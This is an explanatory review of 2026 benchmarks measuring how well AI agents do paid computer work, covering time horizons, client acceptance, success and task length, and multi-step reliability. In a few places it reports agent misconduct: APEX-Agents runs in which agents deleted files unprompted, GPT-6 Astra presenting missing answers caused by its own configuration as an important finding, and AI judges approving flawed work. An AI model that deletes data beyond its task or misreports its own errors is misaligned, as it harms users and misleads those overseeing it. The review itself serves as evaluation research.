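The Center explains that judging this work requires the same skills as doing it. To notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture didn't come from its 3D model, the judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, rotate it and compare its shapes with the picture. Today's agents are weakest at operating this kind of software, so an AI judge tends to miss what an AI worker gets wrong. A written report is easier for a language model to check because the model only has to read it.

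The critic in the new setup may have made the problem worse. The new models' agents revised their work until the critic, another AI, approved it. If the critic and the judge overlook the same flaws, the flaws left after revision are the ones the judge would miss. The Center doesn't discuss this possibility, but could test it by running the judge on work made without a critic.

For these reasons, it matters who graded the November results. The Center says that its partner, Scale Labs, runs the human evaluations and tests models on request, but The Decoder credits the Center's own evaluators. Anthropic doesn't name the graders in its table and refers readers to the model's system card for the methods. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still had Fable 5 in first place in July 2026, before the release of Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show who graded the November results.

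The scores suggest that the grading was similar to the earlier human grading. If the automated judge had produced them and overstated them by a factor of two to three, as before, Fable 5.1's true score would be between 6% and 9%, about half of what people gave its predecessor, Fable 5. A decline that large is very unlikely, so either people graded the work or Anthropic had a much better automated judge than the Center did. Anthropic's percentages also fit the full set of 240 projects, so someone must have given it access to the private ones or run the test on its behalf.

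### Why scores are so much lower than on GDPval

The type of work is probably the main reason. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or slides, while the index leans towards visual and audio work and leaves out content writing.

Visual work is harder for an agent to check than text. A model can reread a report it has written, but to check an animation it has to watch the result, notice that a movement is jerky or that the sound is late, and work out which setting caused the problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures came from agents that couldn't check their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking around or trying things out.

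The projects are also longer, with a median of 11.5 hours compared with GDPval's four. Length itself doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since models in the mid-2026 test did no worse on the projects that took people longest. The number of parts that have to be right may matter more. If an AI got each of the thirty files for the flat right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would deliver a flawless set only 21% of the time. Its chance of passing would be higher, because evaluators forgive minor flaws, but one missing floor plan can make an otherwise good project fail.

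The client standard is stricter in some ways than GDPval's. An AI can win on GDPval with mediocre work if the professional's is worse, but on the index its work also has to be good enough for a client to accept. The professional's work is rarely poor, because Mazeika and colleagues kept a project only if the human deliverable completed it successfully. The evaluators knew which work was the AI's and had watched training videos about common AI mistakes. This probably helped them find real faults, but it may also have made them harsher on the AI than on the freelancer.

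Judging errors also affect the two benchmarks differently. On GDPval, these errors gave weak models some undeserved wins. On the index, evaluators can easily tell that a broken file is a failure, so weak models score close to zero. This is one reason GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the projects on the index.

A score of 100% would be too strict a standard for saying that AI matches human freelancers. The people who made the reference deliverables pass by definition, but another freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fail. Scale Labs lists no human score on its leaderboard. If a second group of freelancers did the same 240 projects, Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be well over half the human rate if evaluators accepted 70% of the group's work, but less than half if they accepted 95%. To measure the human rate, researchers could hire new freelancers for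 a sample of the projects and have evaluators judge their work alongside the AI's without knowing which is which.

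## AI output rated against an average worker, and the effect of task length

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group MIT FutureTech, compares AI with the average worker, whereas GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare it with experienced professionals. People with experience in an occupation rated AI output on a scale that included "average worker" as one of its steps.

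### Sixty thousand ratings

The team started with the 18,786 task statements in O\*NET and used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 (63%) where a language model might save at least 10% of the worker's time. They then used GPT-5 to turn these tasks into concrete cases of about 150 words. Each case had to include all the necessary information and require only a written answer. The published results cover 12,078 cases from 6,648 tasks.

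Five language models, drawn from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each case in at most 700 words. The raters were US residents on Prolific with at least six months' experience in the occupation, whereas GDPval required four years. They confirmed that the case was realistic, then scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. They also estimated how long the task would take a person. The team didn't tell them that AI had written the answers.

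The team discarded and replaced about 43% of the data it first collected because raters had failed attention checks, given nearly identical scores to everything or reported implausible times. The final dataset has 60,845 ratings.

| Score | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Needs editing or redoing | 40% |
| 7 | Usable as delivered, but below average | 10.3% |
| 8 | Usable, and comparable to an average worker's output | 22.7% |
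| 9 | Usable, and better than an average worker's output | 27.0% |

Sixty percent of the answers were rated at least minimally sufficient, or good enough to use as delivered, and 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's. Most of the other 40% would still have been helpful. At most about a tenth of all answers scored 3 or lower, meaning they needed to be substantially or completely redone.

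Workers don't always produce average work either, so the 49.7% shouldn't be compared with 100%. Suppose the quality of human work follows a bell curve, and raters count anything within half a standard deviation of the mean as comparable to average. Then 31% of human work would score 9, and 69% would score at least 8. On that assumption, the models did better than an average worker almost as often as people do but fell short much more often, so as a group they were worse than the typical worker, though not drastically.

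### Longer tasks were only slightly harder

Mertens and colleagues then fitted a success-duration curve, which relates how long a task takes a human to how often an AI succeeds at it:

Success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* log₁₀ *T*))

The log-odds of success are *a* + *b* log₁₀ *T*, where *T* is the time a human takes to do the task, in minutes. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For minimally sufficient quality, *a* is 1.02 and *b* is −0.27. A three-hour task takes 180 minutes, whose base-10 logarithm is 2.26, so the log-odds are 1.02 − 0.61 = 0.41 and the success rate is 60%. For average quality, *a* is 0.57 and *b* is −0.26. For better than average quality, *a* is −0.52 and *b* is −0.21.

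| Human time | At least minimally sufficient | At least average | Better than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 57% | 32% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% |
| 3 hours | 60% | 50% | 27% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 46% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 42% | 23% |

AI's success rate is only 14 percentage points lower on tasks that take a full work week than on 15-minute tasks, even though the week-long tasks are 160 times as long. The decline is just as gradual within most job families, and in about half of the 22 families there is no statistically clear decline.

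The paper's title refers to two ways AI improvement could affect workers. If success drops steeply with task length, each improvement takes AI from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks in a certain range of lengths, which would hit the people who do those tasks like a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, improvement raises success on short and long tasks together, like a rising tide. Mertens and colleagues found that the curve for frontier models from 2025 was higher than for those from 2023 and 2024 but had the same slope. By contrast, the advantage of larger models over smaller ones was mostly on short tasks.

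### What the raters didn't see

The main weakness of the study is that nobody rated a human's work, so the results depend on how good the raters imagined an average worker to be. The team could check this by having real workers answer a few hundred of the cases under the same word limit and mixing their answers in with the AI's. That would also show how often human work gets an 8.

The cases also suit language models unusually well. GPT-4 selected tasks where such models looked useful, and GPT-5 removed any that couldn't be finished in text. The AI gets the relevant facts in a paragraph, whereas a worker might have to look through six files, one of them out of date, and ask a colleague what the client meant. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the cases leave out work with software and repeated exchanges with other people.

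Because of that filtering, installation, maintenance and repair has the highest success rate of any job family, at 69.0%, since the tasks tested cover only the written part of a mechanic's job. Legal work has the lowest, at 49.8%. Office and administrative support is at 63.9%, but management, business and finance, and computing are all at about 56%, so the pooled 60% is often slightly too high for people who work at a computer all day.

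The pooled figures also include small and old models, so they understate what the best models can do. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate, counting any work of at least minimally sufficient quality as a success, rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

### The forecast for 2030

Mertens and colleagues project that if that trend continues, by 2030 the best models will complete most of these tasks at minimally sufficient quality 88% to 97% of the time. The range is 85% to 96% for average quality and 78% to 91% for better than average. They call these figures upper bounds because growth in computing power may slow.

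The survey includes no model newer than August 2025, so this forecast dates from that period. AI has since improved much faster on other tests. In the MIT data, the odds of success grew by about half each year. On GDPval, the best win-or-tie rate rose from 48% to 85% in seven months. That is a sixfold increase in the odds, which would take more than four years at the MIT pace. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, though part of the gain came from a better setup.

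These tests differ too much for a strict comparison. GDPval's models work with files and tools, and their developers have had reason to train them on similar tasks. Still, the forecast now looks cautious for well-specified work. The forecast's fitted trend gives models from late 2026 about 81% on 90-minute tasks, and it would be surprising if Claude Fable 5.2 did no better. Work inside a real organisation is harder. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

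As on GDPval, rating errors could also cap even a flawless AI's measured score, possibly below the forecast.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI by task length, the time horizon that Kwa and colleagues introduced at METR, gives very different results. A model's 50% horizon is the time people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's shortest software tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take people a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

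METR has an agent attempt each task several times, and a program scores the result. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. The researchers then fit a curve for each model:

Success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at the task, so one very slow person has less effect on the average. The fit estimates *h*, the model's time horizon, and *β*, which sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% success rate.

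In the original study, the task length at which a model succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the factor is five, a model with a ten-hour 50% horizon completes 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks. On the MIT curve, tasks would have to be over 100,000 times longer for success to fall from 80% to 50%.

The professionals METR timed didn't know the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. The page also explains that the horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

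A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length can also succeed every time on some of those tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A work week by late 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. Later values come from METR's page, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (which uses METR's data file), and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information on METR's latest update.

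| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.8 hours | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | |

Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, which fits well with the rise from o3's 1.8 hours to a 40-hour week in under 17 months. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave about a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

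The exact task lengths are much less certain than their growth. By May 2026, METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable, because its suite had too few tasks that the best models failed. It had already enlarged the suite in January from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of long ones from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 have measured human times, and the rest have estimates (METR, 2026). *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where the best models of 2025 were improving.

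Horizon estimates also depend on which curve is fitted to the results. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Both changes mean that success falls more steeply with task length than the standard curve shows. The standard curve is too gentle because it is also fitted to occasional failures on very easy tasks.

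In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those estimates could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because hard tasks then count as longer.

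*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with the time a human needs, without assuming the shape of that relationship. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. A model therefore needs far less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

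*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. The models did worse on the judgment tasks. In one, they designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the work-week figure describes software tasks with checkable results and may not apply to a week of a manager's work.

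### Why length hurts on software tasks

In a long software task, each step usually depends on the ones before it. An agent that misunderstands a data format in the first hour may build everything else on that mistake and fail the final test.

In the simplest model of this, the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake for every minute the task would take a human, so doubling the task's length squares the success rate. An agent that completes 50% of ten-hour tasks would complete 25% of twenty-hour tasks and 6% of forty-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR originally found about a fifth, so real success falls a little more slowly than in this model, possibly because agents can notice and fix their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that o1 was much better at this than GPT-4, which often repeated actions that had failed.

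METR's choice of tasks makes the effect of task length stronger. METR requires each task to be one coherent piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task. The rule is sensible for measuring how long a chain of steps an AI can sustain, but much paid work takes a long time only because there is a lot of it, as when a clerk has 300 similar invoices to process.

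### Length and the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken professionals, and found that the success rates of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 were flat or rose slightly with length. It concluded that time horizons don't suit this kind of work. The models can't transcribe a piece of music or try out a real-time game, which takes a professional little time, but they can finish some digital art and programming projects in minutes that take people hours.

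The data are thin, since even Fable 5 completed only 38 of 240 projects, but they are enough to rule out a curve as steep as METR's. If the projects were split into a shorter and a longer half, with typical lengths roughly ten times apart, METR's original slope for a single model would put about 32 of Fable 5's 38 successes in the shorter half and 6 in the longer. The MIT slope would put about 21 in the shorter half and 17 in the longer, a difference too small to distinguish from a flat line in a sample this size. The index is therefore consistent with the MIT study.

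### Reconciling the curves

Mertens and colleagues looked for errors that could explain why their slope differs from METR's. In their data, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27 when a task becomes ten times longer, compared with 1.08 in METR's original data. METR's figure is still 0.99 without the very short tasks, so those tasks don't explain the difference. Averaging over many models doesn't explain it either, because the curves for individual models in the MIT survey are nearly all about as flat.

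Errors in the human task times would flatten the curve by misplacing some tasks on it. The MIT times are raters' guesses, nearly all made after reading the AI's answers. But the typical guess would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of 1.08 into 0.27, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible.

Noise in the ratings probably also flattens the slope somewhat, though they doubt it matters much. Disagreement among GDPval's graders suggests an error rate of 18%. If raters wrongly accept or reject that share of answers, a true slope of 0.42 would look like 0.27. Errors in both times and ratings could explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

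The difference between METR's results and the MIT survey's probably comes more from what the AI has to do than from subject matter. METR tests software, but the survey's curve for computer and mathematical occupations is also flat, with a slope of 0.29. On a METR task that takes a person eight hours, the agent has to carry out the work and produce a program that runs. In the MIT survey, the AI receives a computing task that would take a person 20 hours as a paragraph, and answers in less than two pages. Much of what makes the task long for a person, such as finding the information and keeping track of it, has already been done or isn't needed.

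Mertens and colleagues point out that the 700-word limit should hurt the AI most on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper. This is true of the limit on answers, but the limit on questions probably makes the curve flatter, because it makes a long task look much like a short one to the AI.

This can't explain the Remote Labor Index, where the AI has to produce everything the client ordered. A more likely explanation is the mix of projects. Suppose most short projects were music, which the AI can't do, and most long ones were websites, which it can. Success would then rise with length overall, even if longer websites were harder than shorter ones. The Center could test this by checking how success varies with length within each kind of project. Fable 5 had too few successes for that, but Fable 5.2's 99 might be enough.

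The type of scoring may also matter. An automatic test can reject code for one wrong character, while a manager or client may overlook a clumsy sentence in a long report. That would make long written work more likely to pass than long software work. But people can also be stricter than automatic tests. METR says its agents did substantially worse when people judged their software as a whole than when automatic tests alone scored it.

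For paid computer work in general, then, how long a task takes is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. METR's horizon is a useful measure for long chains of checkable steps, and probably for jobs that consist largely of them. The work-week horizon does not mean that AI can now do anything an employee does in a week, or that it can be trusted with every shorter task.

When success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, even the 50% horizon stops being useful. In the MIT data, the pooled models' horizon is about 100 hours at minimally sufficient quality and under three hours at average quality, so one step on the rating scale changes it by a factor of almost 40. Doubling times have the same problem. In the MIT survey, task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks, but the success rate on any particular task rose only 8 to 10 percentage points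 a year.

A flat curve also means that even short tasks need checking. The best models in the MIT survey reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about five minutes. Data from inside AI companies look similar. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares success on internal work at OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated for the same models from their general benchmark results. At 80% success, the METR estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon for Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's 80% horizon was about 12 minutes.

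One objection Naam discusses is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If nobody could fulfill 15% of the requests, an AI that completes 90% of the others would succeed 77% of the time and have no 80% horizon. A human engineer given the same requests might not have one either, so the companies would need to measure their employees' success rate before treating the 12 minutes as a shortfall in AI.

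## From separate tasks to a whole job

In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, an AI gets one complete request and hands in one result. Employees often get incomplete requests. Suppose a manager writes to an analyst, "Can you update the sales report for Thursday?" The analyst has to know or find out which of three reports the manager means and who will read it on Thursday. The northern region changed its boundaries in spring, so last year's figures aren't comparable, but nobody wrote that down. One number has to come from a colleague in finance who is slow to reply. The analyst has to get all of this right every month, and if the total comes out 40% above the previous month's, should suspect a double-counted file before reporting record sales.

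The evidence on how well AI handles these parts of a job is scattered. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when requests were vaguer, and a lack of inside knowledge also slowed METR's human contractors.

For their benchmark of professional work, *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 227 financial analysts, management consultants and lawyers, who spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their profession. The rest went on learning, administration, communication, meetings and unproductive time. An AI that did all the core work would cover about half of their working time. It wouldn't need to do all of the other half, because some of that time is unproductive and some is spent bringing each other up to date.

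Most employees also get better at a job in their first months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described EBR-bench, a test in which AI models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch saw little evidence that the models learned from their earlier attempts. An AI like that starts each task like a new employee, although good notes can partly make up for this.

### Reliability over many steps

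Much office work consists of linked steps, where a mistake in one spoils the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. A worker who gets each step right 95% of the time will get all twenty steps of a job right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To get all twenty right 90% of the time, the worker must get each step right 99.5% of the time.

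People don't get 99.5% on everything either. They check their work and redo what looks wrong. Suppose a check catches a share *c* of the errors and never rejects correct work, and a second attempt at a failed step succeeds with probability *r*. Then:

Chance that a step ends up right = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *r*

With *p* at 95%, the chance that all twenty steps end up right is:

| Share of errors caught | If a retry succeeds 95% of the time | If a retry succeeds 50% of the time |
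|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% |
| Half | 59% | 47% |
| 80% | 79% | 54% |
| All | 95% | 60% |

A good check can therefore make up for a mediocre worker's errors, but only if the worker can get the step right on a retry. That depends on why the step failed. Someone who made a typing error will probably not repeat it, but someone who misunderstood the request is likely to misunderstand it again, even if a perfect check shows them that something is wrong.

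Vidgen and colleagues ran each AI agent eight times on every task, which shows how much retrying without feedback helps. GPT-5.2 completed 23% of the tasks on an average attempt. It succeeded at least once on 40% of them and all eight times on 11%. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have succeeded at least once on 88% and all eight times on almost none. The eighth attempt raised the share of tasks completed at least once by at most one percentage point.

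An agent that gets useful feedback between attempts should do better than that. Software with thorough automatic tests is the best case, because the agent can run the tests after every change. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes AI completing software tasks that would take people months or years. For work this easy to check, it gives a tentative estimate of between a month and several years for the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. One explanation in the discussion is that many of these tasks are easier than their length suggests, because a huge team of people who each knew little about the project could also finish them.

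Few office tasks come with automatic tests, so companies may ask a second AI to check the first. That helps less if both make the same mistakes. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when models from two different companies failed the same task in a test about following company policies, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells AI testing and data, so it has some interest in the finding, but the result is consistent with the Remote Labor Index, where the automated judge approved too much of the newer models' work.

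The twenty-step calculation is too pessimistic for work where mistakes are easy to recover from. One run of the strategy game Slay the Spire, for example, takes hundreds of decisions. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. It can't have made every decision correctly, but a player can make many mistakes at that level and still win. At the hardest level, where small errors do much more harm, Astra won 17%, while the best human players win an estimated 85%.

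Rare mistakes also matter when an agent works for months. No task in APEX-Agents involved deleting a file, but agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs, or about one in 850. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of those 36, out of 3,840 runs. At GPT-5.2's rate, an agent that handled ten tasks each working day would delete files without being told to about 14 times a year. An employer would notice this, but a benchmark that runs each task once would probably miss a problem this rare. Some of the deletions might be harmless, and three of the eight models made none.

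### Epoch's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch AI has also tested AI on its own staff's work, which is about as close as any published test comes to a real job. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes how Epoch researcher Anson Ho began this testing by giving some of his regular tasks to the best agents of early 2026. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

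*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version from October, the Epoch Automation Reports. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help.

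Epoch scored the results with rubrics that list the requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the models' results if a person had submitted it. They also point out that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. The 65% figure therefore doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to replacing Epoch's staff. The models were better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgment. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with the clearly defined work.

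In one failed task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A new employee could easily make that mistake, but Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. In the formula above, *c* was zero for this error, so no number of retries would have helped.

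In the other, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and a graphic to design. Fable 5.1 didn't pick up from the examples how much to leave out, and it crammed so much into the chart that readers would have trouble seeing its point. A designer at Epoch, given the same task, made a clean and simple chart.

The two failures don't seem to have been caused by a shortage of documents. Epoch supplied about as much context as it gives a new employee. More might have helped, since long-serving staff know more than that, but these results weaken the popular explanation that AI struggles with real jobs only because it lacks access to a company's files and context.

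Hong reported on a second round on November 17, with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch's index of general AI capability. On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1.

Eleven tasks are a very small sample. A model that could pass 24% of such tasks would still fail all eleven about one time in twenty, so failing all eleven doesn't rule out that AI could take over a noticeable part of the work. Epoch's staff and research also aren't typical of all computer work. Designing experiments, for example, isn't part of payroll work. Hong and colleagues therefore conclude only that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch."

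The choice of tasks also lowers the scores a little. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch has since partly automated that task. With the chart task included, Fable 5.1 would have passed roughly one task in twelve instead of none.

### Banking, consulting and law

Two benchmarks test AI on work from highly paid professions, with more clutter than in GDPval. For APEX-Agents, the recruitment company Mercor assembled teams of professionals, including people who had worked at McKinsey, Morgan Stanley and large companies' legal departments. Each team acted out a client project for five to ten days, with one person as the client and the others in roles such as partner and associate. They sent each other emails and messages and made spreadsheets, reports and slides. Everything they produced became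 a "world" for an AI agent to work in, with an average of 166 files, plus mail, chat and a calendar.

The professionals then wrote 480 tasks for 33 such worlds, divided equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one task, described by Brand and Burnham, the agent has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The files include the facts of the breach and articles about the law, but also documents about an unrelated client and privacy laws elsewhere.

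An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement on the task's list, which has about four items on average. When Vidgen and colleagues published the benchmark in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, passing 24.0% of tasks. It met 39.5% of the individual requirements, so its failed answers often contained something useful. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 30% in February. Both models are now several generations old, and Fable 5.2 would probably do much better.

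Vidgen and colleagues checked the tasks by having professionals who hadn't seen them before do 96 of them. Each took 1.37 hours on average. About a tenth of the 96 had a small fault in the request, the requirements or the other task data, and the team then made the same kinds of fixes to the rest of the tasks. The check was meant to show that the tasks were possible and the requirements fair, and the benchmark has no human score to compare with the 30%.

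Two features of the benchmark probably make AI look worse than it is. The task writers could test their ideas on leading models and revise the tasks until they were hard enough, so the tasks lean towards what those models were bad at. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the scaffold holds the agents back, because they have to choose among dozens of special tools for things like editing a footer. Many of these tools only repackage ordinary programming tools that the models already know how to use.

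Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, think these banking tasks are too simple. Their own benchmark has 100 tasks, developed with the help of 502 current and former investment bankers. A typical task is to build a complete valuation model in Excel or the slides a bank uses to pitch for a client's business, and many tasks require several files that agree with one another. Bankers took five hours on average to do a task, and up to 21 hours. The rubrics are far longer, with about 150 requirements per task.

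The human standard is work that a junior banker's boss would accept. Bankers rated the AI's work on a five-point scale by how close it was to something they would send to a vice president or managing director. None of it was ready to send without changes. Lau and colleagues used the ratings to set a more lenient pass mark, roughly equal to "needs light edits". GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models tested in April 2026, passed 16% of the tasks. One of the main obstacles was inconsistency between files, such as slides that didn't match the spreadsheet behind them.

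GPT-5.4's successes were fairly consistent, with 13% of the tasks passed in all three runs. If its 16% success rate had been spread randomly across tasks, it would have passed less than 0.5% of them all three times. A bank could therefore learn which few kinds of task it can delegate, which is more useful than having an agent that does every task well one time in six.

### The hardest tasks, and a whole day at work

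Agents' Last Exam covers much more of the economy. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including engineering, video production and science, with help from more than 250 experts. The experts submitted their own finished projects, which had taken them days or weeks. An agent works on a Windows or Linux computer with the software people in the field use, and a program compares the result with the expert's. One suitable task is to move a running cheetah from one video into footage of a different race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out of each frame and matching the colours.

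In June 2026, agents passed on average less than 1% of the tasks in the benchmark's hardest tier. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, passed less than 10% of that tier and less than half of the easiest one. The same combination had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of work done through text commands, so the low scores on the hardest tier come partly from unfamiliar professional software, and the benchmark isn't a good guide to routine office work.

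The benchmark also leaves out the vaguest requests. Sun and colleagues reject a task like designing a game with monsters, because no program could check whether the result is right, and ask instead for an exact copy of an existing game. This makes the scoring dependable but removes the need to find out what the client wants.

ORGWorld, a benchmark from December 2026, tests whether an agent can keep up with changing responsibilities through a simulated nine-hour workday while following an organisation's rules. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Of the other 16 models, 13 stayed below 20%. If the days were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week 16% of the time. That is a harsh standard, since employees are rarely fired for one bad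 day. The gap between the leaders and the rest suggests that the ability to keep a day's work in order has improved very recently and very fast.

| Test | Human standard | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports | What Epoch requires of employees | 65% of requirements on average; no task good enough to hand over | October 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Every requirement set by experienced professionals | 30% of tasks | February 2026 |
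| BankerToolBench | Nearly ready to send to a senior banker | 16% of tasks | April 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier | The expert's own finished project | Under 10% of tasks | June 2026 |
| ORGWorld | A completed simulated workday | 69.6% of days | December 2026 |

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Companies that build AI can also count how often it succeeds at the work their own staff give it. OpenAI did so in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026. In October, its agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

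These are real requests from people who needed the results, which is a great advantage over benchmarks. But the researchers chose which tasks to hand over and presumably kept back work they thought the agents couldn't do, so 46% is probably too high for all research tasks of that length. The trend may understate progress, though, because people trust agents with harder tasks as the agents improve.

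The average covers kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring whether a new model's training was going well, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind, and the results were independent, an agent would complete both about 20% of the time.

### Are the missing parts few, or do they set the pace?

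One interpretation of these results is that AI already does most of a typical computer job and is quickly becoming able to do the few remaining parts. Another is that the hardest part of a job determines how much of it anyone can hand over, so success on many easier parts matters less than it seems to.

The speed of progress favours the first reading. The odds of success on OpenAI's research tasks nearly tripled in seven months. If they kept growing at that rate, agents would complete about 71% of the two-to-four-hour tasks by May 2027 and 87% by the end of that year. Epoch's staff used to make basic charts themselves and now partly hand over that work. When a model reaches the standard on one more task, the employer gains all at once, because nobody has to repair the result any more. Hong and colleagues expect much larger economic effects as models reach the standard on more tasks.

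The argument from the weakest part is based on how the parts of a job depend on each other. Suppose an AI can instantly do 30 hours of an analyst's 40-hour week, but can't do the other ten, which the analyst spends deciding which questions are worth answering. The analyst can then get through at most four times as much work. The company still needs the analyst, because without those decisions the AI would produce reports the company doesn't need. By this argument, raising OpenAI's 79% on monitoring to 99% would do little for a project that still lacks its serving code.

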